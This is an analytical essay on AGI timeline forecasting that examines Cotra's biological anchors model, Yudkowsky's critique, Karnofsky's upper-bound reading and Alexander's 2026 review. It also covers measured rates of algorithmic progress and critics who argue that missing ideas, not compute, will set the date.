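Yudkowsky also suspects that Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 reflects a long-standing tendency to predict strong AI in thirty years. He cites a rule he attributes to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. He suggests that a model with enough adjustable parameters lets its author arrive at whatever interval sounds reasonable, and that thirty years has sounded reasonable since the 1980s.

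Yudkowsky traces this to a rather different remark. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and noted that, as Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. As Vinge reports it, Platt was complaining about how long people had been making such predictions. Vinge added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Two of Yudkowsky's other examples, Moravec (if read as meaning 2010) and Kurzweil, were each looking 22 years ahead.

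AI Impacts, a research group, had collected dated predictions of advanced AI, and Matthew Barnett drew the thirty-year line on a chart of them. He thought it fitted about as well as one could expect of a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed, saying the actual trend would lie elsewhere. Barnett then ran a regression, as *Biological Anchors* recounts, and conceded that the law didn't look great, since the trend implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put advanced AI more than thirty years away. When he left out every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The reviewer concluded that forecast dates have moved later by about a year per year since 1960, though not obviously since 1980.

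Cotra's model allows medians other than thirty years. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists her own alternative settings, which give medians of 2040 and 2090, or 20 and 70 years ahead. Karnofsky reports that his own median was 40 years and that several people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. But *Biological Anchors* changes the anchor weights and four other settings to match its author's views, and the median moves only from 2052 to about 2065. Users have to change the settings considerably to move the median far from the middle of the century, and this doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's suspicion about how Cotra chose her best guesses.

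Even if Platt's law held perfectly, it would only describe how forecasters behave. If they all pick their parameters to get a date thirty years away, their dates are worthless as evidence, but a brain's computation could still be a useful guide to what AGI will need.

### The estimate as a soft upper bound

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky has misunderstood the estimate's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it very useful. He reads Cotra's date as a soft upper bound, because once somebody can afford her very expensive route, somebody will probably take it or find a cheaper one.

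Treating a biological estimate as an upper bound avoids much of the 20-watt argument. The bound doesn't require the first AGI to use computation the way a brain does, or even to be a neural network. If a new paradigm makes AGI possible with less computation, AGI comes earlier, which is consistent with an upper bound. Karnofsky says the same about the evolution estimate. He thinks it reasonable to reject 10⁴³ operations as a best guess, but he can't see how the number could be irrelevant, since people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

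The bound does depend on the expensive route working. If p is the probability that it works, and somebody takes it as soon as they can afford it, then

P(AGI by t) ≥ p × P(affordable by t, if the route works).

Cotra in effect set p, the probability that the route works, at 90%, since she kept 10% for "none of these". Her 50% by 2052 therefore implies about 56% if the route works. Someone who sets p at 50% gets a minimum of 28% by 2052, and someone who sets it at 10% gets a minimum of 6%. These are minimums because AGI may also arrive by other routes.

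Yudkowsky disputes Cotra's assumption that her design can produce human intelligence at all. He considers it "not only tentative but probably false", since he expects models like GPT to stop improving much as they grow. Karnofsky replies that he has in mind a design not too far from GPT, not necessarily GPT itself, with decades to develop better methods and training environments. He would call that version of the assumption "tentative and probably true".

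By this point they are arguing about whether large neural networks keep improving, not about biology. People can investigate that by training larger networks, and the answer could make p very high or very low without anyone learning anything new about brains.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about how soon a new paradigm will come. Yudkowsky says that if AGI arrives in 2040, it will be by a route that nobody at Open Philanthropy knows how to take. Karnofsky thinks this is too confident, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and if paradigms changed more often before 2012, that was probably because the older ones weren't getting very far. This disagreement matters a great deal for predicting when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't affect the upper bound.

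### Uninformative or too late?

Yudkowsky complains that the 2050 estimate is both uninformative and too late. His "OpenPhil" character objects that he has to choose between these complaints. If today's methods would produce AGI with roughly the calculated amount of compute, better methods will probably produce it sooner, and 2050 is too late. But then 2050 is also a soft upper bound, which is informative. If today's methods would need more compute than that, there's no reason to be sure that AGI will come before 2050.

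Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two complaints. He now says that the biological estimate, on its own terms, is very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own understanding of AI. These complaints are consistent because he can have other grounds for thinking a date is wrong, even if the method that produced it is uninformative.

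Once he separates them, though, his criticisms of biological forecasting no longer support an earlier date. The precedents don't support one either. As *Biological Anchors* points out, the earlier forecasters expected AI too soon, so he is predicting that Cotra will be wrong in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky himself, at nineteen, called 2020 the most realistic estimate for AI that would transcend human intelligence. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, which supports his second complaint but doesn't settle the first.

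Yudkowsky does have some reasons for expecting AGI early. One is that knowledge accumulates, so the most efficient known way of doing anything improves over time. Another is that brains are inefficient. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, apart from a few rare types, and make up for it by working in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate slow parallel parts, but the reverse isn't generally possible. He also says the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. One commenter disputed this, arguing that cells copy DNA at close to the physical limit of energy efficiency, and another replied that energy efficiency isn't the same as computational efficiency. These arguments are about what is possible in principle, and Yudkowsky accepts that the first AGI may well come from a wasteful method.

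The compute-anchored model can't express one of the two complaints, that the estimate is uninformative, because Yudkowsky denies that the central number is worth estimating and offers no dates in its place. If neuroscientists found that brains do a thousand times less computation than Cotra assumed, her dates would move at least seven years earlier at her rates of progress, but Yudkowsky's expectations wouldn't change.

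The critic complains that 2050 is too late, and a user of a compute-based model can match his dates as far as he gives any. He won't name a year, because he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, but he acknowledges that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050. A user could get such a median by making algorithms improve faster in the model, but this would match only some of the critic's reasons. He agrees that more hardware brings AGI closer, but he expects the amount of compute required to fall suddenly when somebody finds a new method, and he doesn't claim to know when that will happen or how far it will fall.

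He does offer one argument that the model can fully express. For people who insist on using biology, he suggests two anchors, the computation that evolution needed to produce brains and the computation that a single brain performs. As people learn more, the computation needed to build AGI moves from the first toward the second, and he estimates that learning to train neural networks has already moved it by ten orders of magnitude. Anyone can enter this in Cotra's spreadsheet by shifting weight from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor. But he calls it "nothing but a clever argument", meant for people whose errors he can't all correct.

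He himself imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. If such a textbook is possible, the world has had enough hardware for decades and has lacked only the knowledge. If a user entered that computer's power as the requirement for AGI, the model would show AGI as affordable today, so here it couldn't reproduce even his dates.

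## How the biological forecast fared, and whether its error was in a parameter

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast to find out why it was wrong. He concluded that the strange parts of the model had held up and that she had mainly misjudged one ordinary-looking parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. If he is right, anyone with her spreadsheet could have corrected the forecast by changing one cell. Yudkowsky had told her to discard the whole calculation, and some critics of Alexander's review think events have shown that Yudkowsky was right.

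Nobody had built AGI when Alexander wrote, so he could only compare Cotra's dates with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Agreement with current forecasts is weak evidence for any date, especially when many forecasters use similar models. Her growth rates are easier to judge because Epoch AI has since measured the actual rates.

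### Growth assumed and growth measured

Alexander took the measurements from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data. Most of the comparison applies to Cotra's model too:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

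The assumed figure for physical compute follows from the other two, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Crox's own totals are further apart, at about 2.5-fold assumed and 12-fold measured.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They did not account for developers running each training job for longer, which is part of why they underestimated growth in physical compute. Effective compute grew about 0.47 orders of magnitude a year faster than they assumed, and algorithms account for 0.36 of that, or roughly three-quarters.

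In the worked example, where the gap is 11 orders of magnitude, growth of 3.6-fold a year closes it in 20 years and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in just under 11 years. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens the 20 years to 12, so Alexander has good grounds for saying that this rate caused most of the error in the growth estimate.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and deliberately lengthened it. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to reach a benchmark, but not the compute needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Alexander adds an explanation from research that came after her forecast, which found that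 the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Hernandez and Brown's task, matching an image classifier from 2012, had become an easy one.

The forecast would still have been wrong without her adjustment, because the best measurement she had, a halving every 16 months, was also too slow. That rate means 1.7-fold progress a year, which shortens the worked example only from 20 years to between 16 and 17.

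Cotra could still have shown how much her forecast depended on algorithmic progress. Her model assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised her for entering halving times as single values instead of ranges. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates, and a formal test would probably have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more of her time.

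### What it took to reach 2030

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to reach the 2030 date that Alexander attributes to Epoch AI's numbers. The first was to use Epoch's measured growth rates, which alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second was to cut the training requirement using 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of five thousand. Together the changes gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth later and tried more and less aggressive scenarios, which gave a mean of about 2030.

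Crox based the lower requirement on what existing AI systems could do, not on biology. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox could work out how much more the 2024 systems would need. The 2.5% is also a judgement, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

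About half of the improvement therefore came from dropping a requirement taken from the biological framework and estimating a new one from existing AI. Both changes alter parameters in Davidson's model, so the affordability rule still holds. But Yudkowsky mainly criticized the biological number, and Crox got his date partly by ignoring it.

Alexander is less critical of the anchors. He points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that the model's dates barely change if we keep only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This shows that the odder anchors had little effect on the forecast, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining one is right, which is the question the critics care about.

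They argue that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right. If five independent guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a little less than a factor of five. But a single guess with no connection to the truth ruins the product, however good the other four are. They think Cotra's requirement was such a guess.

The critics also say that Yudkowsky forecast better. He got the direction right, but he had named no year, and "well before 2050" is an easy target. He had argued that three decades was long enough for somebody to find a route that needed less compute than the one Cotra modelled. He also allowed that AGI might come much sooner through methods that some researchers already knew, in which case a different part of her model would have been wrong. Alexander reads this as an either-or prediction, and thinks deep learning is succeeding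 early without any new paradigm. The compute model can express early success for deep learning, because a user only has to enter faster growth.

### Reasoning at run time

Alexander's strongest claim is that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has occurred, but his critics reply that one has, in how language models use computation. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write out long stretches of working before they answer, so a model can use more computation on a harder question. Some of the computation that used to go into training now goes into running the model.

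Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Anyone tracking physical training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

A defender of the model can count the gain from reasoning models as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much computation in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If the computation needed halves every two years, which is near the fast end of what Cotra assumed, a tenfold gain should take more than six and a half years. At the measured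 growth rate of effective compute, it amounts to about one year of growth. Alexander therefore sees the gain as a kink in the trend, too small to matter much when the whole distance is twelve orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky set a lower threshold than Alexander remembers for what would overturn Cotra's calculation. His example in 2021 was mixture-of-experts training, in which different parts of a network specialise and only some run on each input. He considered it well within deep learning and didn't expect it to succeed, but said that even a shift that small would overturn the calculation if it more than halved costs over two years. Mixture-of-experts models have since become common, though Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at only about twofold. If the tenfold estimate for run-time reasoning is roughly right, that gain easily exceeds Yudkowsky's threshold.

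So the critics are right that this was the sort of change he described, and Alexander is right that a user can enter it as a number. But the tenfold gain comes with much higher running costs, and the affordability rule counts only the cost of training. The requirement should be a curve, R(q), where q is the computation a system may use on each task. The developer must then be able to afford the training, E(t) ≥ R(q), and customers must find the work worth the price of q. One of Cotra's defenders argues that this price soon exceeds the cost of hiring a person, which would limit how far developers can lower the training bill this way. Cotra's spreadsheet had no cell for trading training computation for running computation, but Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy had a section on it, so a compute-anchored model can include it.

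### Whether algorithmic progress is one number

When Alexander replaces 1.3 with 3.0, he assumes that algorithms improve at a definite yearly rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives a well-known estimate close to his. Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is 2.8-fold progress a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. They attributed 60–95% of recent performance gains to larger models and more data, and only 5–40% to better algorithms.

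Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time, recording how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they could measure together reduced it 7.9-fold, including the change from the older LSTM network, which reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The combined gain was smaller than the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

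They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, from about 1.6 million adjustable numbers up to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

There is a simple reason why it can. Suppose that a network's error, above the minimum that no network can avoid, falls as C^(−α) for the old design and as C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training computation and β is larger than α. If the new design matches the old one's performance at C with only C/f(C), then

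f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

for some constant k. When the exponents are equal, f is a constant, and a phrase such as "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning. When they differ, the gain depends on how much computation the developer was going to use.

Extending their curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts it between 3-fold and 46-fold. At 2023 levels, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a new rule for dividing computation between bigger networks and more text accounts for another factor of 3.7. These two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain when measured in orders of magnitude.

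They think a decade of algorithmic progress may have increased efficiency only 20-fold for a developer with just 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they allow for hardware. A 20-fold gain over a decade is about 1.35-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of scale. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more computation each year and invent nothing, its measured efficiency still rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. Part of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may therefore be growth in computation.

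| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | Cost of training a transformative model | about 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image classifier | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it | Recent leading models | 3.0-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | Gain over an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
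| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ FLOP | Gain at a small, fixed scale | about 1.35-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues also mention Whitfill's 2025 argument that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because the data mix up better algorithms with larger training runs. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, moving from 1.3 to 3.0 in this table shortens the worked example from about 16 years to about 11.

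### How far small models can settle this

The largest network in these experiments was about a fiftieth the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers fitted their curves from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and extended them to about 10²², so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. They found that the two big changes still account for most of the gains when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but they warn that the exact multipliers could change.

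The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, tested nothing invented after 2023, and did not explain the 6.5-fold difference between their total and the 22,000.

One of their two big changes gives reason for caution about this kind of work. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how to divide computation between a bigger network and more text. The rule was wrong, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the networks it came from. The finding that some gains grow with scale is fairly believable, since it appears within the range tested, but I would put much less weight on the figures of 352 and 88%.

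### Yudkowsky's historical test

In 2021 Yudkowsky proposed checking Cotra's treatment of algorithms against the past, and he found two of its implications absurd. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, then someone using nothing invented after 2017, and no Transformer, should have been able to match GPT-2 with only about twice the computation. Someone using 2006 techniques should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

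GPT-2 came out in 2019, so by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its advantage over an LSTM would be between their figures of 77-fold for 2017 and 352-fold for 2023. Twofold is far too low, and correcting the rate to 3.0-fold a year doesn't fix this, because that still gives only ninefold over two years.

Cotra's defenders can say that an average isn't meant to hold for every two-year window, and that this one happened to follow the biggest invention in the field. They can also object to the terms of the test, because Davidson defines his requirement as the computation with which the experts of 2020 could have trained AGI after two to five years of experimenting with it. Researchers in 2017 who had been given far more computation, and a few years to get used to it, wouldn't have stuck with the LSTM. But this defence allows inventions that nobody has made yet to count as part of the "2020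 algorithms", which makes it hard to say what the phrase excludes.

The Go example fits the model less well. In 2006 researchers couldn't train networks with many layers, and adding computation didn't help much. If an old method stops improving with more computation, no multiplier connects it to a new one. Mark Xu, commenting on the essay, suggested that every algorithm has a range within which extra computation is useful, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Performance could then rise smoothly with computation as long as researchers kept finding the next algorithm in time. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the relation should stay the same across very different algorithms, and I don't think anyone in that exchange gave her a good reason.

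### The guess that GPT models would level off

Yudkowsky also suspected that if somebody scaled the exact GPT architecture up to the size Cotra had calculated for a human brain and trained it with the techniques of the day, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He expected it to be about as good as GPT-4, which didn't exist yet.

Yudkowsky's guess about where language models would stall looks wrong, since current systems have gone well past GPT-4. Alexander reports that by early 2026 they were completing tasks that take people hours, according to tests by the evaluation group METR. He thinks the scaling laws have mostly held.

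He could answer that nobody has run his experiment. No developer has announced a network with close to the 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers in Cotra's calculation, and the best systems add reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning to the 2021 recipe. GPT-5 helps his case, since OpenAI made it better than GPT-4.5 without a bigger training run. But improving a model without a bigger training run doesn't show that bigger runs had stopped working.

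A result from Gundlach and colleagues also counts against this answer. They built a Transformer without several of its post-2017 improvements, and it gained from extra computation at almost the same rate as the modern version. At small scale, the later changes to the architecture reduced the computation networks needed but did not change how long they keep improving. His better reply is therefore to point to reinforcement learning and reasoning. Only a very large training run using older methods could show whether these rescued a method that was about to stall.

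### A wrong number or a wrong kind of quantity

Most of the error that we can check in the forecast date came from a wrong parameter value. Entering the measured growth rates removes nine of the twenty years in the worked example and about half of the gap between Davidson's original forecast and Crox's. Cotra's approach allowed for this kind of error, since a user who doubted the 1.3 in 2020 could have changed it.

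The model's more lasting fault is that it treats algorithmic progress as a separate curve, A(t), which rises with time whatever happens to compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, much of that progress depends on scale. In the earlier example of a ten-year freeze on physical compute, algorithms in the fitted model kept improving as before, and the chance of AGI was 15.9%. That estimate is too high if many of the gains appear only in larger training runs. Developers might also miss a good idea during a freeze, because its advantage would be small at the sizes they could test.

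This correction makes computation more important, which fits Shulman's view that much software progress follows from hardware. But the Transformer still had to be invented, and hardware trends could not have predicted the year. A modeller could represent such inventions as random leaps. Suppose a leap worth two orders of magnitude comes on average once a decade. Over twenty years we would expect two, with a 14% chance of none and a 32% chance of three or more. At the measured rate of growth, each leap moves the date by about two years, so these leaps would widen Cotra's forecast without overturning it. Yudkowsky expects larger leaps, and the model provides no way to estimate their size.

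The commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another problem, with the forecast's starting point, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much worse 2020 algorithms were than the brain partly from her table comparing natural and engineered systems. Most of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have reached a similar figure and called it the requirement for that year's algorithms.

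The base year matters a lot because the model lowers the requirement every year after it. If the figure belonged to 2000, the requirement in 2020 would be a thousand times lower if it halved every two years, and more than three billion times lower if it fell 3.0-fold a year. Replacing the old rate with the measured one therefore makes the forecast depend even more on the starting year, which the biological comparison doesn't determine.

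## The objection that missing ideas, not compute, set the date

Some researchers think methods like today's can't lead to AGI, because existing AI lacks an ability that more compute won't supply. If they are right, AGI has to wait until somebody works out how to supply that ability. A graph of effective compute doesn't show when that will happen, so better estimates of growth rates and the starting year wouldn't improve a compute-based forecast.

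### What the critics think is missing

The critics disagree about what the missing ability is. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person or animal foresee the result of an action. He argues that text contains too little information about how things behave for a language model to learn this, and that a system that produces its answer one word at a time can't plan properly. He wants to train networks on video and have them predict the gist of what happens next, not every pixel.

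The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks work well on cases that resemble their training data but are unreliable on others. Someone who has learned to add can add numbers of any size, and Marcus attributes this to symbolic reasoning, which means applying explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. He says bigger networks only approximate such rules over a wider range of cases. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

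Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing ingredient is experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen if the model acts. They have no goal in the outside world, so they cannot tell from an outcome that they made a mistake. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions.

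Patel has a more practical version of this complaint. He wrote in 2025 that human employees are valuable mainly because they pick up context and learn from their failures over months on the job, whereas a language model begins each session roughly where it began the last. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, takes a similar view. He told Patel in November 2025 that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He didn't think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models still generalise far worse than people do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Like the companies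 building data centres, Sutskever has a financial interest in the question, since he needs investors to believe that a good idea can beat a bigger data centre.

### Byrnes and the algorithm of the cortex

Steven Byrnes is the hardest of these critics to fit into a compute-based model, because he thinks AGI needs very little computation and may still be decades away. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he says AI lacks the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He requires that an AGI be able, for example, to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human help.

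Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million copies of a similar unit, each with roughly six layers, which start out more or less random and learn from experience. Humans used this one design to invent farming, science and computers, although evolution hadn't shaped it for any of them. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into the genome, which is rather small, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. Yet nobody knows how it works, and neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that did everything a human cortex does. He concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found.

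One commenter doubted this and cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. We might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm when neurons carry it out differently. The commenter added that several rivals to the Transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that scale matters more than design. But developers also train those rivals to predict text, so Byrnes would expect them to have the same limits.

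Even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, language models might still reach AGI by another route. He firmly believes they can't, but he doesn't try to prove it in the essay. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he says he keeps some of his reasons private because, if they are right, they could help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

The reason Byrnes gives is that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Imitation produces impressive results quickly, but he sees no clear way for it to go far beyond what people already know. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand may ask what it means, while a language model trained on that sentence learns to produce it. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. He doesn't think a language model could do that if its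 training data contained no grammar.

In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He now compares language models to chess engines, which get better every year without becoming any more likely to run a company. Language models may keep improving at some things, he says, but they will always be bad at others that matter a great deal. This makes his view harder to test, since a rising score counts against it only if the test measures something he expects them to stay bad at. He also hasn't published all his reasons for expecting this.

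He also considers the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that very profitable inventions are seldom made many years after they become possible, though wheeled suitcases were. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize, and he says the proof might still look simple once found. His main answer is that the brain works and nobody can explain how.

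### How much computation Byrnes thinks AGI needs

Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could train human-level AGI from scratch. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) explains the figure, starting from Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP. Byrnes prefers the low end of each range, which gives about 10¹³ FLOP a second, or 10¹⁴ with some allowance for error.

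He thinks even this is probably too high. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more computation than multiplying the numbers directly, and simulating neurons may be similarly wasteful for someone who knows what the neurons are computing. He lowers the estimate by another factor of about 100 for this reason, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP a second as a very conservative upper bound. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a 2023 gaming GPU, can do 8.3 × 10¹³.

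Running at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for a year comes to

10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Two of his other remarks imply somewhat larger totals. He notes that raising a baby into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work, which would be 6 × 10²² FLOP. He also says that AGI would need a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP.

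All three totals are smaller than the 10²³ FLOP that, according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a user enters 3 × 10²¹ FLOP as the training requirement, a compute-anchored model returns a date in the past. Extending the measured 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute backwards from GPT-3 puts that date at about 2017.

Byrnes thinks he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, because researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks for saving computation and use brute force instead. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell told him that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, because one GPU has too little memory. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the RTX 4090 reaches full speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas most of the brain's connections are silent at any given moment. But a thousand times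 3 × 10²¹ is 3 × 10²⁴, which is less than GPT-4 used, so the model would still put AGI in the past.

The most important assumption is how much data a system needs to learn. For people, the ratio of training computation to a year's running computation is about 20. Byrnes cites Karnofsky's estimate that for AI it might be several hundred million. Multiplying Byrnes's figure for a year of running by 300 million gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the 10³¹ of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Byrnes's and Cotra's estimates of how fast a brain computes are therefore fairly close. Nearly all of the gap between their training estimates comes from Cotra assuming that AI will need as much training data as neural networks do, while Byrnes assumes that somebody will find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

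Byrnes's hardware estimate applies to three years after the method becomes widely known, and the first AGI could be much less efficient. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects somebody to use an early version on a far larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The size of the largest available cluster would then help set the date. Byrnes thinks there will hardly be time for this, because he expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of work.

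### Whether allowing for breakthroughs explains the date

A defender of Cotra can reply that her report already allows for breakthroughs as well as steady progress, and that discovering the algorithm of the cortex would be a breakthrough. So Byrnes hasn't found anything that her framework rules out.

A compute-based model can include a breakthrough, but the user has to enter its size and its chance of happening in each year. Byrnes supplies the size, since he says how much compute will be required afterwards, but he has to get the timing from somewhere else. His forecast in 2025 was "probably 5 to 25 years". He supports the lower end by noting that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He also relies on his own sense of how far along researchers are. None of this is a quantity in a compute-based model,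 so adding a breakthrough to the model doesn't explain the date.

A better reply is that computation can substitute for understanding. Carlsmith writes in his report for Open Philanthropy that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecast of training requirements therefore covers some of the difficulty of finding the right software. Cotra's evolution anchor takes this argument furthest. Evolution produced the cortex without understanding anything, using 10⁴¹ FLOP by her estimate, so engineers with that much computation might find the right algorithm by blind search.

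But this limit is too distant to help much. If physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's level in 2022, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2050, and developers would run out of money long before then. Byrnes thinks somebody will probably have found the algorithm by 2050 anyway.

Some people who expect language models to fall short hold a view that Cotra's model can express. Byrnes distinguishes people with theoretical objections, like himself, from people who expect the world to run out of data or computing power before language models become transformative. The second group can enter their view in Cotra's spreadsheet by raising the requirement and lowering the ceiling on compute.

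### Whether compute finds ideas

Another defense of compute-based forecasts is that researchers find ideas by running experiments, so cheaper computation brings the missing idea closer. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP as roughly the computation of a human lifetime, and says that training with that much cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. A laboratory with $10 million could run 50 such experiments at the 2025 price and more than 300 at the 2030 price. Somebody who expects AGI around the time researchers can run many experiments of this size is using something close to Cotra's lifetime anchor.

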